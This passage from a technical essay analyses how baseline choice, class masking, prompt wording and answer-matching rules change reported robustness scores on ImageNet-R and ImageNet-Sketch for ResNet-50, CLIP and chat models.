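| All 1,000 classes | 23.9% | 63.9% | 40.0 |

Both gaps are for the same network and renditions, but the right one is 56.0 points, which is also the one Hendrycks and colleagues report. The 40-point gap compares cartoons of goldfish and lighthouses with photographs that include radiators, velvet and 120 breeds of dog. The network also has five times as many wrong answers to choose from on those photographs. Both differences lower the accuracy on photographs, so the 40-point gap understates the effect of the renditions.

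ImageNet-200 isn't a perfect match either, because its classes are equal in size and those of ImageNet-R probably aren't. Averaging the accuracies of the 200 classes on both sets would fix this. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the notes to timm's published scores, points out that researchers also use the validation photographs to choose between versions of a network during training. This probably makes accuracy on those photographs a little too high, and the gap a little too large.

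### Easier classes or fewer rival answers

ResNet-50 is right on 76.1% of all validation photographs and on 92.1% of ImageNet-200. Two things change between these figures: the photographs come from different classes, and the mask removes 800 possible answers. Let b be the network's accuracy on the ImageNet-200 photographs with all 1,000 answers still allowed. Then

92.1 − 76.1 = (b − 76.1) + (92.1 − b)

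The first bracket is the effect of easier classes, and the second is the effect of fewer rival answers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report b, so nobody can work out the split from their paper. These are three hypothetical values:

| b | Easier classes | Fewer rival answers |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | −2.1 | 18.1 |
| 80% | 3.9 | 12.1 |
| 88% | 11.9 | 4.1 |

Masking to leave fewer answers never lowers a model's score, but limiting the test to 200 classes can, if those classes are harder than average when all 1,000 answers are allowed.

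Measuring b takes almost no work, because it uses the logits that already produced the 92.1%, without the mask. For anyone who scores ImageNet-R without a mask, b is also the right baseline, since the network then has 1,000 possible answers on both the photographs and the renditions.

Even with b, the second bracket depends on which answers the mask removes as well as how many. Removing 89 dog breeds helps a model classify a photograph of a beagle more than removing 89 kinds of furniture does. To isolate the effect of the number of answers, someone could draw many random sets of 200 classes and score each with its own mask. If those sets averaged 86%, having fewer answers would account for about 10 of the 16 points, and the choice of these particular classes would account for the other 6.

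### The methods that Hendrycks and colleagues compared

The ImageNet-R paper tests larger networks, more training data, self-attention and several kinds of data augmentation. The self-attention module, CBAM, helps a network relate distant parts of an image. Adversarial training uses images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead the network. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor, and style transfer repaints the training photographs in the style of artworks. AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations such as shifting the image or reducing its number of tones.

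DeepAugment is the paper's own method. It takes a network that normally compresses or sharpens images and randomly alters it, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. It then passes each training photograph through the altered network, which produces a distorted picture that usually still shows the same object. The classifier trains on these pictures together with the originals.

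The table gives errors in percent. ResNeXt-101 is a larger network related to ResNet-50. The last column shows what the gap would be using the error on all 1,000 classes. It assumes that networks with the same name in the paper's different tables are the same networks.

| Network | All 1,000 classes | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R | Gap from ImageNet-200 | Gap from all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
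| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 | 40.0 |
| + larger ImageNet collection | 22.4 | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 | 40.4 |
| + CBAM | 22.4 | 7.0 | 63.2 | 56.2 | 40.8 |
| + adversarial training | 46.2 | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 | 22.4 |
| + speckle noise | 24.2 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 | 37.9 |
| + style transfer | 25.4 | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 33.1 |
| + AugMix | 22.5 | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 | 36.4 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 | 34.5 |
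| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 | 29.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.7 | 6.2 | 57.5 | 51.3 | 36.8 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 6.1 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 27.8 |
| + Instagram images | 17.8 | 4.1 | 24.2 | 20.1 | 6.4 |

Among the versions of ResNet-50, adversarial training has the smallest gap and also the highest error on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment with AugMix has the lowest error and the second-smallest gap. The change in the gap is the change in error on renditions minus the change in error on photographs:

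adversarial training: 4.7 − 17.2 = −12.5 points

DeepAugment with AugMix: −10.7 − 0.1 = −10.8 points

Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy on renditions and lowered its accuracy on photographs much more, so the gap shrank, which looks like an improvement. A classifier that guessed at random would have the best gap, zero. The gap is useful for describing how far accuracy falls, but it is a bad way to choose a network.

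Closer comparisons also depend on whether one uses the error or the gap. CBAM, a form of self-attention, lowers the error on ImageNet-R by 0.7 points but widens the gap by 0.2, because it helps slightly more on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that self-attention doesn't help on ImageNet-R, but for this network that is true only of the gap. For three larger networks, a different kind of self-attention raised the error on ImageNet-R by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Style transfer has a smaller gap than DeepAugment but a higher error.

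Using the wrong baseline, all 1,000 classes, can also change which model has the smaller gap. ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix has a smaller gap than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 when the baseline is ImageNet-200, but a larger one when it is all 1,000 classes. Similarly, the larger ImageNet collection appears to narrow ResNet-50's gap slightly when the baseline is ImageNet-200, but to widen it when the baseline is all 1,000 classes.

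A few of the paper's gaps also don't match the errors it reports. In a separate comparison of DeepAugment's variants, it lists one version with errors of 7.9% and 60.3% and a gap of 55.1, but the difference is 52.4.

### timm's differences from clean accuracy

The timm library publishes each network's drop in accuracy on several test sets. According to *Validation and Benchmark Results*, it calculates the drop on ImageNet-R by comparing accuracy there with accuracy on the validation photographs of the same 200 classes. ImageNet-A has a different list of 200 classes, so timm tests the networks separately on the validation photographs of those classes. For ImageNet-Sketch, timm uses the full validation set, since the sketches cover all 1,000 classes.

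This is the right baseline in each case, and timm provides the clean results for both 200-class lists as separate files. But a reader who compares the drops across test sets can still draw the wrong conclusion. The figures for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Sketch below come from Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

| | Photographs | Renditions | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept |
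|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 | 39% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 76.2% | 24.1% | 52.1 | 32% |

ImageNet-R looks like the harder shift when measured by points of accuracy lost, but ImageNet-Sketch looks harder when measured by the share of accuracy kept. The measures disagree because a network that starts at 92% has more points to lose than one that starts at 76%. Finding out which kind of picture is harder would require scoring both sets on the same classes with the same mask.

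### Effective robustness

More accurate networks usually do better on shifted images too, so a gain on ImageNet-R may only mean that a network is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They tested 204 ImageNet models, of which they class 78 as standard: trained only on ImageNet-1k, with no special attempt at robustness. When they plotted the standard models' accuracy on ordinary photographs against their accuracy on a shifted test set, the points usually fell close to a line. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

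ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary photographs, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted set. β gives the accuracy on the shifted set that the line predicts from acc₁. A standard model should have a ρ near zero.

The line is straight only after the accuracies are rescaled. Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy a to its log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), and fit the line to those values. (They call this "logit scaling", but it doesn't involve a classifier's raw scores, which are also called logits.) The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger change than going from 50% to 51%.

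They illustrate the idea with two models. One falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted images, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but they would call the first more robust because it loses less accuracy.

Like the gap, this measure can reward a method that makes a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that uses the method with the same model f without it:

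τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful method should have both a positive ρ and a positive τ. In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, adversarial training fails this test because its τ is −4.7 points. DeepAugment with AugMix passes, with a τ of 10.7 points and a ρ on ImageNet-R that Taori and colleagues put at 10.2 points.

Computing relative robustness still requires choosing f. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) raised this and asked what to do when the method is itself a new network design. The choice matters even for ResNet-50, because training recipes have improved. Hugging Face's *Results* lists a ResNet-50 from timm with 79.0% accuracy on photographs, compared with 76.1% for the original. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) reports a ResNet-50, probably the same one, with 79.0% on photographs and 42.5% on ImageNet-R. The original with AugMix scores 41.0%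 on ImageNet-R, which is five points more than without AugMix but 1.5 points less than the ResNet-50 with the better recipe.

### What a mismatched class subset does to the line

For test sets with fewer classes, Taori and colleagues measure acc₁ on the matching ImageNet classes. They also redrew their main plots with accuracy on all 1,000 classes and found that this didn't change their conclusions. Those plots didn't include ImageNet-R, but the numbers from Hendrycks and colleagues allow a rough check for it. The estimates of ρ below use a line through only two standard networks, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, drawn first with their ImageNet-200 accuracies and then with their accuracies on all 1,000 classes.

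| ResNet-50 with | Gap, ImageNet-200 | Gap, all 1,000 | ρ, ImageNet-200 | ρ, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ImageNet collection | 55.8 | 40.4 | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| Adversarial training | 43.5 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45.2 | 29.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 |

The gaps change by 15 to 21 points, but ρ, a model's height above the fitted line, changes by less than one point. This is because the line moves with the models if they all use the same baseline. The line also becomes steeper, because these two networks differ less in log-odds on the full validation set than on ImageNet-200. A model would move relative to the others only if its accuracy on the 200 classes were unusually high or low for its accuracy on all 1,000.

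Two networks are too few for a reliable line, and the adversarially trained network is far outside their range. Still, the estimate of 11.0 for DeepAugment with AugMix is close to the 10.2 that Taori and colleagues got from a line through many more models.

Mixing the two baselines is a much more serious error. Suppose someone fits the line to ImageNet-200 accuracies but then uses the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on all 1,000 classes, which is 76.1%. The same rough line then predicts 12.9% on ImageNet-R. ResNet-50 actually gets 36.1%, so it would seem to have an effective robustness of 23 points. The highest value that Taori and colleagues found for any model on ImageNet-R was 29.1. A paper that takes its line from one source and its photograph accuracy from another could therefore report high effective robustness for an ordinary network. The opposite mistake gives a prediction of 78.8%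 and an effective robustness of −43 points.

### Does robustness to artificial changes carry over?

Many methods make classifiers more robust to artificial changes, such as added noise, blur or adversarial pixel changes. In an early version of their paper from late 2019, Taori and colleagues argued that these methods rarely help with natural shifts, meaning test sets of unmodified images. That version covered ImageNetV2 and a set of video frames. In the later version, they covered more shifts and found "often little to no transfer" from artificial to natural ones. The correlation between effective robustness to artificial shifts and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

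Hendrycks and colleagues took their ImageNet-R results as clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness methods can't help with natural shifts. ImageNet-R counts as a natural shift because nobody altered its images to test classifiers, and style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment each reduced the error on it by five points or more.

Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their tests, and confirmed the main result. They found an even higher effective robustness, 22.7 points, for an adversarially trained network with extra layers that remove noise from its internal signals. Its relative robustness was also positive, at 5.7. But DeepAugment had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had a ρ of −0.08, almost exactly on the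 line.

The correlations on ImageNet-R were also mixed. Effective robustness and robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 across all the non-standard models, and 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training.

Hendrycks and colleagues are right on the narrow question, because a single natural shift on which augmentation clearly helps disproves the claim that it never does. Their result also holds whichever photograph accuracy is used as the baseline. DeepAugment with AugMix left accuracy on photographs almost unchanged, both on the 200 classes and on all 1,000, so better general accuracy can't explain its gain of 10.7 points on renditions.

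But "often little to no transfer" allows for exceptions, and Taori and colleagues told NeurIPS reviewers that their claim that only more data helps was limited to ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Augmentation also had limits in Hendrycks and colleagues' own results. They trained networks to recognise types of business from North American storefronts and tested them on storefronts in France. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 56.7%, compared with 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. Augmentation didn't help much with changes in how clothes were photographed either.

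The two papers therefore agree more than their wording suggests. Augmentations that disturb colour and texture help with renditions, which also differ from photographs in colour and texture, but do little for most of the other natural shifts in either paper. So a score on ImageNet-R doesn't measure robustness in general.

The papers also differ over extra training data. Taori and colleagues found it to be the most effective approach on ImageNet-R, while Hendrycks and colleagues found that it hardly helped. The result depends mostly on which data is used. The large gains came from models trained on a billion Instagram images or 300 million images collected by Google, and both datasets may include renditions. Taori and colleagues asked the researchers behind the Instagram models how many renditions their data contained, but had no figure when they published. Models trained on 100 million Flickr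 images or on the larger ImageNet collection had an effective robustness near zero or below.

### The same augmentations on ImageNet-Sketch

If augmentation helped only with ImageNet-R's 200 popular subjects, its gains should mostly disappear on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 classes. Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 versions of ResNet-50 on both sets. They found that images had been prepared inconsistently for some published scores, so they ran every test themselves on the same system. The table shows some of their accuracies, with the change from ordinary training in brackets.

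| Training | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| AugMix | 41.0% (+4.9) | 28.5% (+4.4) |
| DeepAugment | 42.3% (+6.1) | 29.5% (+5.4) |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8% (+10.6) | 32.6% (+8.5) |
| Photographs and stylized photographs | 41.6% (+5.4) | 29.7% (+5.6) |
| Noise | 36.6% (+0.5) | 20.0% (−4.1) |
| Adversarial | 38.9% (+2.8) | 21.9% (−2.2) |

The augmentations that Hendrycks and colleagues favour help on the full class list. DeepAugment with AugMix raises accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 8.5 points, a slightly larger gain relative to the starting accuracy than on ImageNet-R. The drawings that the two sets share are too small a part of ImageNet-Sketch to explain this gain, so the benefit almost certainly extends to the 800 classes that ImageNet-R leaves out.

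Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, also report 24.1% on ImageNet-Sketch for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 28.5% with AugMix. They give 26.9% for training with stylized photographs, which matches the score of a model in Gavrikov and Keuper's tests that went back to ordinary photographs at the end of training. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* lists 46.7% on ImageNet-R and 32.6% on ImageNet-Sketch for "DeepAugment", but these are the scores of DeepAugment combined with AugMix. A reader who takes the label literally will overestimate DeepAugment alone by about four points on ImageNet-R and three on ImageNet-Sketch.

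Older networks benefit as well. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 10.3% to 18.1% when the researchers trained the network on images passed through random filters, which alter texture but mostly preserve shape. Training with stylized photographs gave 17.6%. Both gains are much larger than the one-point gain Wang and colleagues got from PAR.

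Gavrikov and Keuper's version of adversarial training improves accuracy on ImageNet-R but lowers it on ImageNet-Sketch. One possible reason is that it blurs fine distinctions, which matter less on ImageNet-R because the mask removes most of the look-alike classes. But sketches also lack the colour that many ImageNet-R pictures have, and that could matter more. Scoring ImageNet-Sketch on the same 200 classes, with the mask, would help separate these explanations.

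It also differs from the adversarial training in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 4.7 points. Both networks were trained against pixel changes of the same maximum size, but Gavrikov and Keuper's used a different training procedure and classifies 63.9% of photographs correctly, compared with 53.8% for the other. One trained network having the worst error in the table is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training as a method.

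### Averaging the test sets

Gavrikov and Keuper average the scores on three test sets and call the result "Concepts". The test sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet, which consists of validation photographs repainted by a style-transfer program and sorted into 16 broad categories.

| Training | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
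| Ordinary | 36.2% | 24.1% | 37.1% | 32.5% |
| Adversarial | 38.9% | 21.9% | 43.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8% | 32.6% | 57.5% | 45.6% |
| Photographs and stylized photographs | 41.6% | 29.7% | 91.0% | 54.1% |

The network trained on stylized photographs has the highest average of these four by more than eight points, although DeepAugment with AugMix scores higher on both sets of real renditions. Its average is highest because one of the three tests, Stylized ImageNet, uses the same kind of image that it trained on. Gavrikov and Keuper themselves found that Stylized ImageNet, unlike most of their tests, correlated little with the others, which is a good reason to leave it out of an average.

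Leaving out photograph accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Average accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is 30.1% with ordinary training and 30.4% with adversarial training. These averages are nearly equal because adversarial training raised accuracy by 2.8 points on one set and lowered it by 2.2 on the other. The average therefore doesn't show that someone who needs to classify colourful cartoons should choose a different network from someone who needs to classify pencil drawings.

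An average of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch accuracy also has no clear photograph accuracy to compare with. ImageNet-R has 200 possible answers and ImageNet-Sketch has 1,000, so neither ResNet-50's 200-class photograph accuracy of 92.1% nor its 1,000-class accuracy of 76.1% is the right match. The baseline would have to be the average of the two, 84.1%, which is not the model's accuracy on any actual test.

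The average is also oddly weighted toward black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-Sketch supplies half of it, and the same drawings can make up as much as a third of ImageNet-R, so sketches determine between half and two thirds of a score meant to cover paintings, toys, tattoos and embroidery too. Gavrikov and Keuper also publish the separate scores, but a reader can't recover them from a paper that gives only the average.

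## 2021 to 2026: Class names and written answers as labels

CLIP's label mapping is a list of written class names, not a fixed set of outputs that can be numbered or masked. Whoever tests it decides which names to offer and how to word them, and these choices can change a score by several points even when the model and pictures stay the same.

### Zero-shot scoring, step by step

To classify a drawing of a goldfish, a program does the following:

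1. It writes a prompt for each candidate class, such as "A photo of a goldfish."
2. CLIP's text network turns each prompt into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers.
3. CLIP's image network turns the drawing into an embedding of the same length.
4. The program computes how closely the drawing's embedding points in the same direction as each prompt's.
5. The class with the highest similarity is the answer, and it counts as correct if it matches the label.

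With u for the image's embedding and v_c for the embedding of class c's prompt, the similarity is

s_c = (u · v_c) / (|u| |v_c|)

With several prompts per class, the program can average their embeddings into one v_c. It needs to do this only once, because the prompts are the same for every image. The stored embeddings serve the same function as ResNet-50's last layer, but they come from text instead of labelled photographs. Newer encoders work the same way. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes building such a classifier from the 1,000 ImageNet category names.

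The similarity CLIP computes between the drawing and "goldfish" doesn't depend on which other names are on the list, so offering CLIP only ImageNet-R's 200 names gives the same answers as offering all 1,000 and masking the other 800. A paper that reports giving CLIP "the ImageNet-R class names" is therefore reporting the equivalent of masked accuracy, even if it doesn't mention a mask.

### What the names and prompts decide

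Radford and colleagues measured how the wording of labels affects accuracy on ImageNet photographs. Putting each class name into "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare name, and averaging 80 different prompts added another 3.5. The total gain of 4.8 points is more than twice the 2.2-point gap between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 on the same photographs.

Bare names cause trouble partly because some are ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give ImageNet's two "crane" classes as an example. If both classes have the same prompt, they get the same similarity for every image, and a program that breaks ties in a fixed order will never choose the one that comes later. This lowers accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by at most about 0.1 percentage points, and the two "maillot" classes could lower it by as much again. ImageNet-R contains none of these four classes.

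A class name can also be ambiguous even when no other class on the list shares it. In web captions, "drake" may well refer to the musician more often than to a male duck. ImageNet-R's own list uses "duck" for that class, so a tester who uses that list will probably get a better score than one who uses ImageNet's names, even with the same model and pictures.

Some researchers rewrite the names to fit the photographs. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a hand-edited list in which "black-footed ferret" became "domestic ferret", because nearly all the pictures in the class show domestic ferrets. The paper's results, measured here against ImageNet's original labels, show the effect on related classes. EfficientNet-L2 learned from ImageNet's labels, whereas the other two models answer with names.

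| Model | "Domestic ferret" photographs | "Polecat" photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 10% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 78% | 34% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 74% | 66% |

Only about a third of ImageNet's "polecat" photographs show the intended animal, the European polecat, which is hard to tell from a domestic ferret. A model that classifies images by class name is unlikely to label the rest as polecats. EfficientNet-L2 could learn what the photographs in the "polecat" folder look like, whatever animals they show. Some of its lead on photographs therefore comes from learning how ImageNet labels them, which doesn't help with drawings.

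Kisel and colleagues could also have learned the best text embedding for each class from labelled images, but they decided against this because the test would no longer have been zero-shot.

Prompts can also mention the medium. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is a photo of a" for ImageNet but changes "photo" to "sketch" for ImageNet-Sketch. *Perception Encoder* (2025) has one set of ImageNet prompts that includes drawings, sketches, origami and toys as well as photographs.

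Changing "photo" to "sketch" can change an answer only if it raises the similarity of some classes more than others. For example, a drawing of a lighthouse might have a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a comic book" and 0.25 to "a photo of a lighthouse", which gives the wrong answer. Because comic books are full of drawings anyway, the similarity to "a sketch of a comic book" might be only 0.27, while the similarity to "a sketch of a lighthouse" rises to 0.30, which corrects the answer.

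Like the mask, this gives the model information about the test. That's reasonable for someone who needs to sort sketches, but ResNet-50 can't use it, and two text-based models are comparable only if both get the same prompts. Radford and colleagues measured their 4.8 points on photographs, so the effect on renditions could be larger or smaller.

### CLIP scores higher on renditions than on photographs

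Radford and colleagues report these zero-shot accuracies for the best version of CLIP. The ResNet-50 figures, given earlier, come from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Gavrikov and Keuper.

| | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 36.1% | 24.1% |

CLIP scores 12.7 points higher on ImageNet-R than on photographs. The photographs come from 1,000 classes, including all the terrier breeds, and the renditions from 200, so the higher score doesn't show that CLIP recognises a cartoon goldfish more easily than a photographed one.

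CLIP's accuracy on the renditions should be compared with its accuracy on ImageNet-200, but Radford and colleagues don't report the ImageNet-200 figure separately. ResNet-50 allows a rough estimate, because it has almost the same accuracy as CLIP on all the photographs and gains 16.0 points when the test is limited to ImageNet-200. If CLIP gained as much, it would get about 92% of those photographs right and score about three points lower on the renditions. CLIP would be better on renditions than on photographs of the same classes only if limiting the photographs to those classes raised its accuracy by less than 12.7 points. That's possible, since CLIP never learned ImageNet's labels and may make different mistakes from ResNet-50, but I doubt it.

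ImageNet-Sketch needs no such estimate, because it has the same 1,000 classes as the photographs. CLIP still loses 16 points on the sketches, but ResNet-50 loses 52, so CLIP's advantage on renditions is very large.

The original CLIP's advantage must come mainly from its training data, not its use of class names. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) trained CLIP-style models on ImageNet photographs with their captions, and compared them with ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on most of the shifted test sets, and neither came close to the original CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise finds that models trained on those captions typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on shifted sets. Radford and colleagues say the original CLIP's training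 data probably included a lot of creative content.

### Names or a trained layer

An image encoder can also classify pictures without using class names. One method, which *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* uses, is to find the ten training photographs whose embeddings are closest to the picture's and take their most common label. Another is to freeze the encoder and train a new last layer with 1,000 outputs on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Both methods work for encoders trained only on images, such as Meta's DINOv3.

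*DINOv3* (2025) reports results with a trained layer for its own encoder and for several that also have text networks. These encoders include Meta's Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, a multilingual family from Google (*SigLIP 2*, 2025). *Perception Encoder* reports zero-shot results for some of the same models, so the two methods can be compared. CLIP's figures are all from Radford and colleagues.

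| Encoder | Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | names | 76.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% |
| | trained layer | 85.4% | 84.2% | 57.4% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | names | 83.8% | 95.7% | 74.7% |
| | trained layer | 87.9% | 85.2% | 64.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | names | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| | trained layer | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% |
| Perception Encoder | names | 85.4% | 96.5% | 76.5% |
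| | trained layer | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| DINOv3 | trained layer | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% |

For all four encoders that have both results, the trained layer raises accuracy on photographs and lowers it on both rendition sets. With the text embeddings, CLIP was more accurate on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. With the trained layer, it is 1.2 points less accurate on ImageNet-R, although the encoder and the pictures are the same. This is probably because the layer learns only from photographs, while the text embeddings come from captions for all kinds of pictures. The layer can therefore come to rely on cues such as the orange of a goldfish, which a pencil sketch lacks.

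The choice of scoring method can affect reported accuracy more than the choice of model. On ImageNet-R, Perception Encoder's 96.5% in one paper is 5.4 points above DINOv3's 91.1% in the other, but the gap is only 1.1 points when both models are scored with a trained layer. On ImageNet-Sketch, the same change shrinks the gap from 5.2 points to 0.6.

There is also no fixed correction. EVA-CLIP-18B loses more than ten points on each rendition set, and its gap behind Perception Encoder on ImageNet-R grows from 0.8 to 7.0 points. Image size may explain some of this, since the zero-shot test used images 224 pixels wide and the trained layer used 448.

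The trained layer has 1,000 outputs, so its ImageNet-R score also depends on whether the researchers masked the 800 outputs for classes that ImageNet-R lacks. Without a mask, some of the drop on ImageNet-R would be due to scoring. But accuracy also falls on ImageNet-Sketch, which includes all 1,000 classes and needs no mask.

Training the whole network on ImageNet can do more damage than training only a new layer. When Xiao and colleagues did this with a medium-sized CLIP model, its accuracy rose from 68.3% to 80.7% on photographs but fell from 77.6% to 64.0% on ImageNet-R and from 48.3% to 45.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. The loss on ImageNet-R is about four times as large as the loss on ImageNet-Sketch. One possible explanation is that ImageNet training also teaches the network to separate similar breeds and objects. This would offset some of the damage on ImageNet-Sketch but help less on ImageNet-R,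 where the mask has already removed most of the look-alikes.

### ImageNet-R is nearly full, ImageNet-Sketch is not

The best zero-shot scores on ImageNet-R are now close to the highest its labels allow. Perception Encoder gets 3.5% of the images wrong, or about 1,050. Volkov and colleagues roughly estimate that 456 of the labels are wrong, which could account for over 40% of its errors.

Differences between the top models' scores have become too small to mean much. In *Perception Encoder*'s results, six of the largest models score between 95.7% and 96.6%, and each score can shift by about 0.2 points depending on which images happened to be collected. The scores also come from different groups. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which introduced the first SigLIP, reports no zero-shot tests on renditions, so the Perception Encoder researchers ran them. If wording can change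 CLIP's accuracy on photographs by almost five points, a lead of 0.1 points over a model that another group tested doesn't show which is better.

ImageNet-Sketch leaves more room for improvement. Perception Encoder gets 23.5% of the sketches wrong, about four times the 5.6% of labels that Volkov and colleagues estimate to be bad. But 94% is not a realistic target, because some classes look the same in a sketch, and the model scores only 85.4% on photographs with the same 1,000 class names. The gap between photographs and sketches, which is 8.9 points for this model and was 16.0 for CLIP, is a better measure of how much models can still improve.

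Scores have improved little lately, despite room to improve. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, scored 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 77.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, both from 2025, do about as well on ImageNet-R and slightly worse on ImageNet-Sketch. But more people can now use models that score about this well, because the newer models are open and CoCa's weights are private.

ImageNet-R is still useful for encoders that learn from images alone. With a trained layer, DINOv2 scores 81.1% on it and DINOv3 scores 91.1%. That is a gain of ten points, compared with 5.9 on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.1 on photographs. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) measures classification only on the ImageNet photographs, where leading encoders now differ very little.

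### Written answers from chat models

A chat model that accepts pictures, such as GPT-4o, answers in words. The scorer has to match those words to one of the classes, which can go wrong in ways that don't arise with ResNet-50 or CLIP. *What Do You See?* (2024) describes a photograph, labeled "ballpoint", of a pen with a cartoon dog on it. Google's Gemini answered "Snoopy". Even a correct answer may not match the label exactly, as when Gemini writes "The image class is cat" for "cat".

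Kisel and colleagues tested how much the scoring method matters, using 31,250 ImageNet validation photographs from 625 classes. They gave the models all 1,000 class names and asked them to choose one. The strict scoring rule counts any answer not on the list as wrong. A more lenient rule uses a text encoder to replace such an answer with the class name closest in meaning. In a separate test, they gave no list, let the models name the object freely, and matched each answer to the closest class name in the same way.

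The table shows accuracy on ImageNet's original labels.

| Model | Off-list answers | List, strict | List, lenient | No list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

The lenient rule can't lower these scores, because it changes only answers that already counted as wrong. It raises LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 9.3 points and InternVL3.5's by 0.2. InternVL3.5 is slightly ahead of Qwen3-VL under the strict rule but 2.4 points behind under the lenient one. The strict rule partly tests how well a model follows instructions, which InternVL3.5 does very well.

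Without a list to choose from, InternVL3.5 drops from second place to last, and GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3-VL shrinks from 11.5 points to 2.2. Earlier work had found that models always do worse with free answers than with a list. Kisel and colleagues attribute that finding to the matching method, which checked whether the answer contained the class name. With better matching, two of the four models score higher with free answers than with a list.

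For each chat model, Kisel and colleagues chose the text encoder that gave the best accuracy without a list, which slightly favours the free answers. The score also depends on both the chat model and the encoder that matches its answers to class names.

Multiple-choice questions avoid off-list answers, but they can make the task far too easy. Kisel and colleagues showed GPT-4o 625 photographs, one from each class, with four options for each photograph, and varied how they picked the three wrong options.

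| Wrong options | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three random classes | 99.6% |
| Three classes with similar names | 95.9% |
| Three classes that another classifier often confuses with the right one | 90.7% |
| All 999 other classes | 74.7% |

The model and the photographs are the same in every row. Similar names make weak distractors because the objects they name may not be similar. For "lens cap", choosing by name gives "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap". An earlier study by Liu and colleagues used similar names and found a drop of only 2.3 points for an older model, which made multiple choice look safer than it is. Even with the hardest set of three distractors, accuracy is 16 points higher than with the full list.

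Smaller decisions also affect accuracy. Asking for a class number instead of a name cut LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 42.6% to 7.7% and GPT-4o's by four points. Sending ten photographs per request instead of one cut LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy to 27.2% but barely affected GPT-4o's.

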